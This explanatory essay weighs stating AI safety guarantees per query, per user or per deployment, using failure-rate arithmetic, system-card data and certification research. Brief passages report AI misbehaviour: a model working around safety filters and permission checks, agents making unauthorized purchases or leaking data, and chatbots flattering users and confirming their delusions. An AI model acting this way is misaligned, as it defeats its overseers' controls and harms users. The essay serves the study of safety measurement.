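# Should AI safety guarantees be stated per query, per user or per deployment?

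## Why rare harmful outputs still occur, and what a guarantee must specify

A safety guarantee for an AI language model is a stated limit on how often the model will produce harmful output. Language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, generate text in reply to what users type, and some users ask for help with fraud, malicious software or weapons. Developers therefore use safeguards, which are any measures that stop or limit harmful use. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and banning accounts.

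Safeguards make harmful outputs rare but seldom rule them out. A popular service answers billions of queries, so even a tiny failure rate per query can make at least one failure nearly certain. Any limit on the risk therefore depends on the unit of exposure, which is what the risk is measured over, such as a query, a user-year, an attacker's campaign or a year of deployment. A query is one input to a model and the resulting output. A deployment is all use of a model, or of a company's models, over a stated period.

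### How a model comes to give a harmful answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The standard calculation gives no token a probability of exactly zero, so no answer has a probability of zero either. Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer by many orders of magnitude, but not to zero, so a request that is refused once may succeed on a later try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* when they sent identical requests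 to five small open models 10,000 times each.

Operators can remove some of the randomness. With greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same answer. The software can also discard the least probable tokens before each draw, and a filter can block a particular string of text without exception. These measures do not rule out harmful outputs in general. Under greedy decoding, a given wording of a request produces a harmful answer either every time or never, but nobody can check all the wordings that users will try. Blocking one string still leaves many other ways to convey the same information.

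Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one response from the model to that query shows a behaviour of concern, such as giving instructions for making a toxic gas. A tester can estimate this probability by running the query many times and taking the fraction of outputs that show the behaviour.

An elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models under test. Rewording could change the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had an elicitation probability of roughly one in a million on Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but its most harmful rewording had a probability of 19%.

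A service receives many kinds of queries, so a figure for the service has to average over them. The per-query failure rate, written p, is the share of queries from a stated population that yield a harmful output. It equals the mean of the elicitation probabilities across that population, and very different distributions can have the same mean. If p is one in 2,000 for a population of 1,000 queries, every query may have that same small probability, or 999 may have a probability of zero while the last one fails half the time. Jones and colleagues note that much of the risk in a deployment often comes from the queries with the largest elicitation probabilities, which puts real services nearer to the second case. The choice of population matters at least as much, because p will be far lower among ordinary users' questions about homework and email than among requests from people looking for weapons.

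### The parts of a guarantee

A complete guarantee specifies the harmful event, the unit of exposure, the bound, the confidence in the bound, and the conditions of use. "The model is 99.99% safe" is not a guarantee, because it omits most of these and so nobody could check it. An invented example with all five is "With 95% confidence, at most one in a billion queries to the consumer service over the next year, with the present filters running, will yield usable instructions for making a nerve agent."

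The estimated probability of harm can change with the definition of a harmful event, even if the model stays the same. Jones and colleagues used three measures for dangerous chemical and biological instructions: the probability of one specific harmful output, the probability of a telling keyword within that output, and the probability that a freely sampled answer contained the keyword anywhere. The keyword measure gives higher probabilities than the specific-output measure. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge to score each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given failure rates at least as high. A harmful output does not necessarily injure anyone, so a limit on harmful outputs needs further argument to establish a limit on harm in the world.

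Even the query, the simplest unit of exposure, needs a definition. Adam Fry of OpenAI put ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" at about a fifth of Google's (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). That count covers each question that sends ChatGPT to the web (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*), so it omits every message the model answers without searching. Queries also differ greatly in size. A single instruction to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can set off hours of work. Inside OpenAI, such work through the company's Codex agent accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*. A failure rate per query therefore counts a few lines of text and a long chain of actions as one query each.

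The bound is the number itself, and a guarantee must also state its type, since "one a year" may mean an expected count or a maximum. Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports the bound. A low bound with weak evidence may be less useful than a higher one that testers have established well. If 10 outputs in a sample of 10,000 are harmful, the best estimate of the elicitation probability is one in a thousand, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in a thousand. Establishing a bound for real use is harder because test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the work by Jones and colleagues, gives the example of a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent) that fails thousands of times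 in an evaluation and then works after a million attempts in real use.

Finally, a guarantee must specify which model version, safeguards, users and period it covers. A failure rate that testers measured with filters running does not apply to a version without them. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that deployment queries may be more likely to produce failures. Data from a trial release can partly correct for this difference, but not for later changes in what people ask.

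### From a rate to a total

The cumulative risk of a deployment is the expected number of failures, or the chance of at least one, over all its queries. If the per-query failure rate is p, the expected number of failures in n queries is np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The second formula holds because all n queries pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one fails in every other case.

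The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that queries fail independently, but the expected count np doesn't require this. Jones and colleagues use a more general version, called aggregate risk, that gives each query its own elicitation probability: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). When all these probabilities are small, using their average p gives almost the same result.

When np is small, the expected number of failures, np, is nearly equal to the chance of at least one failure. That chance is 0.995% at np = 0.01 and 9.5% at np = 0.1. The gap widens as np grows, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. When p is tiny, the chance is very nearly 1 − e^(−np), which gives 39% at np = 0.5, 63% at np = 1 and 95% at np = 3.

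The expected number of failures is easily confused with the probability of at least one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output. They write that the probability of at least one harmful output, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, is approximately nε, which equals 1, where ε is the probability per query and n is the number of queries. If ε is exactly one in a million, the model would produce one harmful output a day on average, as they say, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, not 100%. Some days would have two or three failures, and about 134 days a year would have none. The slip does not affect the paper's results, but it would matter in a guarantee, because an average of one failure a day does not mean a failure every day.

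### One failure rate in several units

A service with 100 million users who each send 10 queries a day handles a billion queries a day. If it fails on average once in a billion queries, it fails about once a day.

| Unit of exposure | Queries covered | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 0.000000001 | 1 in a billion |
| One user-year | 3,650 | 0.00000365 | 3.65 in a million |
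| One day of deployment | 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| One year of deployment | 365 billion | 365 | practically 100% |

Measured per query, the service seems almost perfect, since 99.9999999% of its answers are free of the harm in question. The yearly risk to each user also seems low. About one user in 274,000 would encounter a failure in a year, and someone who kept up the same usage for 60 years would face a risk of roughly one in 4,600. Over a year of deployment, however, the same service with the same safeguards produces 365 harmful outputs, and the chance of a year with none is negligible.

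The user-year figure is an average over users, who all behave alike in this example. In a real service, a person who sends 100 queries a day would run ten times the risk of a person who sends 10, if their queries were otherwise similar. The table has no figure per attacker, because people who try to defeat the safeguards send different kinds of queries, which have their own failure rate, and an average over all users does not apply to them.

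ChatGPT handles more traffic than the service in this example. In August 2025 OpenAI reported more than 3 billion user messages a day and 700 million weekly users across ChatGPT's free, paid, business and education plans, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an OpenAI usage study that gives about 18 billion messages a week on the consumer plans alone by July 2025, or about 2.6 billion a day. That is a little under four messages a day per weekly user, compared with ten in the example, but ChatGPT has seven times as many users. At one failure per billion messages, 3 billion messages a day would produce an expected three failures a day, or 1,095 a year.

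The daily number of messages has very probably grown since, although no later total seems to be public. In the interview that Schwartz reported in November 2026, Fry said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, in a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the 1.2 billion are weekly users and each sends as many messages as the average user did in August 2025, the total is now around 5 billion a day. This growth doesn't change the failure rate per query, but it raises the expected number of failures per year in proportion.

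### Four positions on the unit

Limits on risk can appear in frontier safety policies and in safety cases. A frontier safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published set of rules for managing severe risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Neither definition specifies a unit of exposure, and there are four main positions on which unit a limit should use.

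A safety guarantee could limit risk per query, per user, per attacker or per deployment. A per-query limit would cap the share of queries that yield a harmful output. A per-user limit would keep each user's risk over a year of use at or below a stated level. A per-attacker limit would cover everything that a person or group trying to cause harm with the model attempts during a campaign. A per-deployment limit would cap the expected number of failures, or the chance of at least one, however many people use the service.

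## The case for limits per query

The main practical argument for a per-query limit is that a developer can check it before releasing a model. Testers run the model on a set of prompts, count the harmful answers, and repeat the test after any change to the model or its safeguards. Whether a service meets a limit on failures per year also depends on how many queries it receives, which the developer does not know in advance or fully control.

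The per-query rate also stays the same when a service grows, as long as people keep sending the same mix of queries. Harmful answers then increase only as fast as useful ones. Under a cap on the yearly total, a service with a thousand times the traffic of a rival would need a failure rate a thousand times lower. A company could meet such a cap by splitting one large service into ten small ones, each with its own allowance, without reducing the total risk to the public. A per-query limit removes the incentive to do this. xAI's policy includes numerical thresholds of this kind.

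### Failure rates in system cards

Developers already publish per-query rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for two sets of single prompts, each covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. One set contains requests that are harmful or clearly violate the company's usage policy, and the other contains requests on sensitive subjects that the model should answer. Anthropic ran both sets through its API without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), and again with the system prompt from its consumer site, claude.ai. Neither run included the extra filters and monitoring that the company uses in production.

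| Model | Harmful requests assisted, API | Harmful requests assisted, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, API | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

These figures show how a per-query rate can serve as an engineering target. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than the three older models. The claude.ai system prompt cut its rate of harmful assistance by a factor of 11, but also made it refuse about one benign request in 300. A developer can weigh these two effects directly because both are measured as shares of queries. However, the rates are comparable only within one round of testing. Anthropic notes that the older models' results differ from those in earlier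 system cards because it has since updated the tests.

The rates apply only to the prompts used to measure them. Suppose that a service receives a billion queries a day and one in 10,000 resembles Anthropic's harmful test prompts. At a failure rate of 0.47%, those 100,000 queries would yield 470 harmful answers a day. The failure rate over all traffic would then be about one in two million, 10,000 times lower than on the test set.

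The main safety benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are harder still. OpenAI built their conversations around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Such benchmarks can show which of two models does better on difficult cases, but not how often users will encounter a failure. To get closer to real use, OpenAI also simulated the model's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats that result mainly as evidence about internal use, since outside customers set different tasks.

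### An average over a population

People use "per query" for three claims of different strength. An average bound limits the share of harmful outputs across a stated population of queries. A single-prompt bound limits the chance of a harmful output when the model answers one exact prompt. An all-inputs bound limits that chance for anything a user could type. System cards estimate averages, which are the weakest of the three.

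*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) turned such averages into guarantees. Its method helps a developer choose a system prompt. The developer runs the model with each candidate prompt on a sample of user queries and scores every answer for a fault such as toxicity. A statistical formula converts each prompt's scores into an upper bound for the whole population of queries, and the developer keeps only the prompts whose bound is low enough.

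Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest formula for bounding an average, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the failure rate in the sample, where n is the number of queries and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 500 queries and 95% confidence, the margin is 5.5 percentage points. In a test on code generation with samples of that size, Zollo and colleagues got tighter bounds from a more refined formula.

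The guarantee requires that the sample and the real queries come from the same distribution. Zollo and colleagues broke this requirement by computing a bound on a chatbot's median toxicity score from ordinary conversations, then sending the chatbot queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The guarantee failed because the actual median was 0.00083, above the bound of 0.00078. A corrected method, which also used unscored examples of the provocative queries, gave a bound of 0.01541. That bound held, but it was about 19 times the actual median.

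Critics can object that an average hides the worst queries. In Anthropic's test, most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from one policy area, illegal substances, and the overall rate does not show this. Zollo and colleagues partly met the objection by bounding quantiles as well as averages. In their chatbot experiment, they compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries and required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. On new queries, the prompt with the most helpful answers broke this limit, while the most helpful prompt that had passed the check stayed within it. Still, the limit does not restrict the other 7.5% of answers, which would be 75 million a day on a service with a billion queries a day. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover each individual.

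A low average failure rate limits how many queries can have a high probability of failure. If the average is p, then at most a share p/t of queries can have a failure probability of t or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above p. With an average of one in a million, at most one query in 100,000 can have a failure probability of 10% or more. On a service with a billion queries a day, that still allows up to 10,000 such queries daily. This might be tolerable for rude answers but not for weapons instructions, so a developer worried about severe harm needs to know the failure probability for particular prompts.

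### A bound for one prompt

An estimate of a prompt's elicitation probability from repeated sampling varies from one test to the next. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead computes limits on this probability that are certain to hold. Starting from an empty answer, its program repeatedly picks the most probable unfinished answer, has the model compute the probability of every possible next token, and extends the answer with each one. An automatic checker labels each complete answer the program reaches as acceptable or as a violation.

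At any moment, the model's possible answers therefore fall into three groups: acceptable, violating and unresolved. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 60% and the violations 15%, which leaves 25% unresolved. The chance of a violation is then between 15%, if all the unresolved answers are acceptable, and 40%, if they are all violations. Further computation narrows this range, but it is valid whenever the tester stops.

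Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on three tasks with 300 prompts each. The prompts were meant to elicit leaked email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a violation was certain to exceed 10%. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a rival method based on sampling, using less than a quarter of the computation. Of the 300 toxicity prompts, 279 were risky for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and 54 for Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-4B.

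The sampling method that BEAVER was compared with also had to produce bounds that are certain. Ordinary sampling with a 95% confidence interval takes much less computation when violations are common. If seven out of ten answers to a prompt are violations, those ten answers are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation exceeds 10%. BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds are certain, but to compute them the tester needs the model's next-token probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get for commercial models. The bounds also hold only if the software samples from those probabilities unchanged, and they depend on how the checker defines a violation.

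Answer length is a harder constraint, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with it. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore capped answers at 16 or 32 tokens, roughly one or two sentences. Even then, the bounds were often wide. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the lower and upper bounds on the chance of an acceptable answer averaged 68% and 91%. They also counted a prompt as safe if the chance of a violation was at most 10%, which is far too loose for a severe harm. The method can prove that a prompt is dangerous, but it cannot yet prove that a long answer to a weapons question has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful.

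Single-prompt bounds can nevertheless improve on averages. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their prompts at random from a large set of requests placed in adversarial contexts, so they could use the sample to estimate how many prompts in the whole set were risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy set were risky for each of the five models. An average can hide a few dangerous prompts among many harmless ones, and developers can avoid this by also reporting the share of prompts with a high chance of failure.

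### A bound for every input

A bound for a single prompt does not cover other wordings of that prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that holds for every possible input. The method suits services with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for health questions. It combines a large general model with a small guide model, which the developer trains only on text about the intended subject. The large model generates an answer, and the guide model computes how probable that answer is as text on the subject, without seeing the user's prompt. If the large model assigns the answer a far higher probability than the guide model does, the system discards it and tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

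Let L(y|x) be the large model's probability of giving answer y to input x, and G(y) the guide's probability for the same answer. The system accepts y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where N is the answer's length in tokens and k sets how strict the test is. The large model proposes y with probability L(y|x) on each try, so the chance that the system returns an acceptable y is at most 2^(kN) × G(y) per try and at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y) over T tries. This bound does not depend on x, so a user cannot raise it by rewording the input.

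Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of proper answers. In all three cases, the bound was below one in ten billion for 95% of the off-topic texts they checked. Tighter guarantees lowered the medical model's accuracy on a standard set of questions, from 73.4% without a guarantee to 66.7% when the bound on every off-topic text in the test had to be at most one in 100,000, and to 47.7% at one in ten billion.

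The bound applies to each forbidden answer separately, and a harmful idea can take many forms. For a service that receives 10 requests a second and whose owner can accept one off-topic response a year, Emde and colleagues recommend a bound of about one in a billion. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so this bound is low enough for one particular answer. With 1,000 forbidden answers, each with a probability of one in a billion, the total would be one in a million per request, or about 315 failures a year. Emde and colleagues recognize that they can't add up the bounds in practice, because nobody can list every forbidden answer, so they check a finite sample instead.

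The guide model also evaluates an answer without taking the question into account. In one of the paper's examples, a tax chatbot could reply "Once a year" to a question about how often to shower, because the same words would be a good answer about tax returns. The method is harder still to apply to a general assistant, which has no narrow subject on which to train a guide. The strongest per-query claim therefore applies only to services with a narrow subject, and only to their individual answers.

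### Whole conversations

Harm can also build up over several messages, none of which would count as a failure alone. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) therefore bounds the failure rate per conversation. Its framework, C3LLM, starts from 68 harmful goals, 28 chemical or biological and 40 involving cybercrime, with 100 related queries for each. Four sets of rules specify how likely each sequence of queries is. For every goal and every set of rules, Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations at random and had another model judge whether each contained a catastrophic reply. They used the results to compute a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate over all the conversations the rules could produce.

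The results varied widely between models. For DeepSeek-R1, the typical interval on cybercrime ran from 72% to 94% under the least favorable rules. For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological goals, it ran from 0.1% to 10.6% under all four sets of rules. The upper end is high partly because the sample was small. Even 50 conversations without a failure would leave an upper limit of 7.1%.

The choice of population also mattered for cybercrime, where Claude Sonnet 4's interval was 2.8% to 20.5% under one set of rules and 19.5% to 46.7% under another. A rate for single queries could also be misleading, because a model with a low failure rate per message may have a much higher rate per conversation. In 95 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and rules, the lower limit for Claude Sonnet 4 in conversations was more than five percentage points above its failure rate when it received the same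 queries one at a time. Wang and colleagues call this comparison rough because the two tests cover different sets of inputs.

### What counts as a query for an agent

A second objection is that the query is no longer a natural unit when one instruction to an AI agent can set off thousands of actions. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). If the rate were exactly 0.01%, tasks with 1,000 completions each would produce, on average, one such incident for every ten tasks.

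The choice of unit can change which of two agents looks safer. OpenAI tested agents on workplace tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose two agents each fail in 3% of their tasks, with one failure in each failed task. Agent A takes 1,000 quick actions per task and finishes in an hour. Agent B takes 100 actions per task over six hours, mostly spent waiting for other programs to finish. Agent A has the lower failure rate per action, but Agent B has the lower rate per hour.

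| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Failures per 100,000 actions | 3 | 30 |
| Failures per 100 hours | 3 | 0.5 |

The agents are equally safe per task, but A is ten times safer per action and B is six times safer per hour. The rate per action is easy to manipulate. A developer could halve it without preventing any failures by making the agent split each action into two smaller ones. A rate per task is harder to manipulate this way, and it lets users compare the risk with the benefit of a finished task. For an agent that runs continuously and has no clear tasks, a rate per hour may be more useful.

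Supporters of per-query limits can reply that the unit can be redefined, and developers already use units other than the single query. Anthropic, for example, reported by session how often Fable 5 used a fallback, in which a filter detects a risky request and passes it to a weaker model. More than 95% of early sessions had no fallback, according to a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. If each session had 20 requests and at most one fallback, fewer than 0.25% of requests would have triggered the filter.

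Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) discuss more formal versions of this reply in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. One existing approach guarantees, at a stated confidence, that an agent will obey a rule with at least a given probability over any window of a fixed number of steps. Bensalem and colleagues propose separate guarantees for three stages of an agent's work: checking the plan against the user's wishes and the rules, checking that the surroundings are suitable, and controlling the actions as they happen. These guarantees can be combined into one for the whole task. If each stage fails in at most one in 1,000 tasks, at least 99.7% of tasks have no failures, even if failures at different stages are related, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the three stages' chances of failure.

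Redefining the unit makes testing harder. An agent's actions depend on its earlier ones, so 1,000 actions from one task provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate tests. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating bounds from such dependent records as an open problem. For now, testers can get a more reliable rate by treating each task as a single test, but a task may take hours to run, while a model can answer a prompt in seconds.

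## The case for limits per person using the system

A person who uses a chatbot every day bears the combined risk of all those conversations, and a limit per query or per task does not cap that total. A per-user limit would cap it, much as regulators in some other industries limit the risk to any one individual. "User" here means the person who may be harmed, not someone trying to harm others.

A person's risk of encountering a failure rises with use. At one failure per million queries, someone who sends 10 queries a day has a 0.4% chance of encountering a failure in a year, while someone who sends 200 a day has a 7% chance. Real use is uneven. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but a small group, under 2%, use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to company figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).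 OpenAI also found that people use ChatGPT more often over time, so a constant failure rate per query means a rising risk per person.

Heavy users may also face a higher failure rate per message. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. If someone sends 20 times as many messages as the average user, and long conversations make their failure rate five times as high, they can expect about 100 times as many failures.

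### Harm that builds up over time

Messages that each seem acceptable may cause harm that builds up over months, not only within one conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. A test that checks each answer separately for harm would probably pass most of these compliments, but thousands of them could help convince someone that they had made a historic discovery.

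The median conversation in the logs Moore and colleagues studied had 14 messages, so a limit per conversation would miss anything that built up across chats. However, they recruited people who reported harm, so their logs can't be used to estimate how common that harm is. The logs also aren't enough to establish that the chatbots caused the delusions, since people who are becoming delusional may use chatbots more.

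In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with simulated users. A language model played people with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. It held 810 conversations of up to 10 exchanges with nine chatbots, and another model scored how concerning the chatbots' replies were. The replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Simulated users with no vulnerability received less concerning replies. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one, the replies over the next five exchanges were less concerning too.

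Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that developers should judge mental-health safety by the conversation rather than the single output. Their results do not give failure rates for ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. The results also do not justify a limit per person, because ten exchanges may take only minutes, and a per-query test could catch some of the same replies if testers placed the query late in a conversation.

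The argument for per-person limits depends more on risks that span conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one such risk, in which a user shows subtle signs of harmful intent in one chat, then makes a related request that looks innocent in another.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The share of people affected by a problem can differ greatly from the share of messages affected. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both shares for three kinds of possible distress.

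| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. Of 800 million people, 0.07% is 560,000 and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

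Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in one message in 10,000, but in about one user in 1,400. The gap depends on how many such messages each affected user sends. In mid-2025 the average weekly user sent about 26 messages a week, so 1,000 users would send 26,000 messages, and 2.6 of those would show these signs. They would come from 0.7 users, or roughly four messages per affected user. If each affected user had sent only one, the share of users would have been 0.26%. The suicide figures do not allow the same calculation, because OpenAI's user count covers only explicit signs, while its message count also includes implicit ones.

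All these shares measure the condition of users, not failures of the model, since a person may mention suicidal thoughts and receive a good answer. OpenAI reported the model's behavior separately, using automated tests on more than 1,000 conversations for each kind of distress. The updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, and in 92% of those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, up from 27%. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 8% or 9% is not the failure rate in real use. For real use it gave only relative changes, such as a 65% fall in undesired responses about suicide and self-harm. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent received a bad answer in a given week, though 1% would be 12,000 people.

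Weekly shares also don't measure how many people a problem affects in a year. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could range from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people each week. OpenAI cautioned that small changes in method can greatly alter estimates of such rare events. It published no new shares in its May 2026 update on sensitive conversations.

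### Disempowerment in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have measured a subtler kind of harm, which they call disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study counts a conversation as disempowering if it moves the user toward false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level.

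Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, but still above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which is again a trait of the user, not the model. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They regard these as likely lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the chat to say so.

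Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Someone who mainly asks about a troubled marriage therefore runs a much higher risk per conversation than someone who mainly asks about code. User complaints may not reveal the problem, since people gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average.

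Sharma and colleagues argue that such episodes compound, because a person who acts on distorted beliefs may end up in circumstances that reflect them. They could not test this because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. The rates they report could therefore mean very different risks per person. If every user had one conversation a day, each with an independent 0.076% chance of severe potential for distorted beliefs, 24% of users would have at least one such conversation in a year. The overall rate would be the same if one user in 1,000 had the problem in 76% of conversations, about 277 times a year, and nobody else ever did. A per-conversation limit would allow both cases or neither.

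### Differential privacy

The most developed theory of whether to protect a single event or a whole person comes from research on data privacy. Differential privacy limits how much published statistics can reveal about anyone in the underlying data. The publisher adds random noise so that the same results would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used the technique, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

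The formal definition, as *Individual Differential Privacy* and other papers give it, compares two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one record. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) calls such datasets neighbors. A randomized algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbors and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

The number ε is the privacy loss, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can make a result at most 1.105 times as likely.

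What a privacy guarantee protects depends on what counts as one record. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) distinguishes event-level privacy, which hides a single action, from user-level privacy, which hides a person's entire history. Under an event-level guarantee, a person's protection weakens with each action they contribute. Suppose a company publishes statistics about chatbot queries with an event-level ε of 0.1, and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a person's queries are in the data. The table shows how confident the observer could become, in the worst case, that the queries are there.

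| Queries from one person | Total privacy loss (ε) | Largest change in a result's probability | Observer's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 times | 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

A guarantee that protects each query well may give almost no protection to someone with 100 queries. Privacy loss also adds up when a company publishes several statistics from the same data. *PriPeARL* (2018), which describes LinkedIn's system for reporting on advertisements, gives an example in which one click counts toward 36 statistics. If ε = 1 for each statistic, the total loss could reach 36 for that click and 360 for a member who clicked 10 times.

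User-level privacy sets one limit for everything a person contributes, but it makes results less accurate. If each person can add up to 100 queries to a count, the standard method needs 100 times as much noise as it would to protect one query with the same ε. *Element Level Differential Privacy* (2019) warns that user-level protection may be too strong for practical use. One remedy is to cap how much data each person contributes, which *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) studies. According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) recommends user-level privacy as the safest default.

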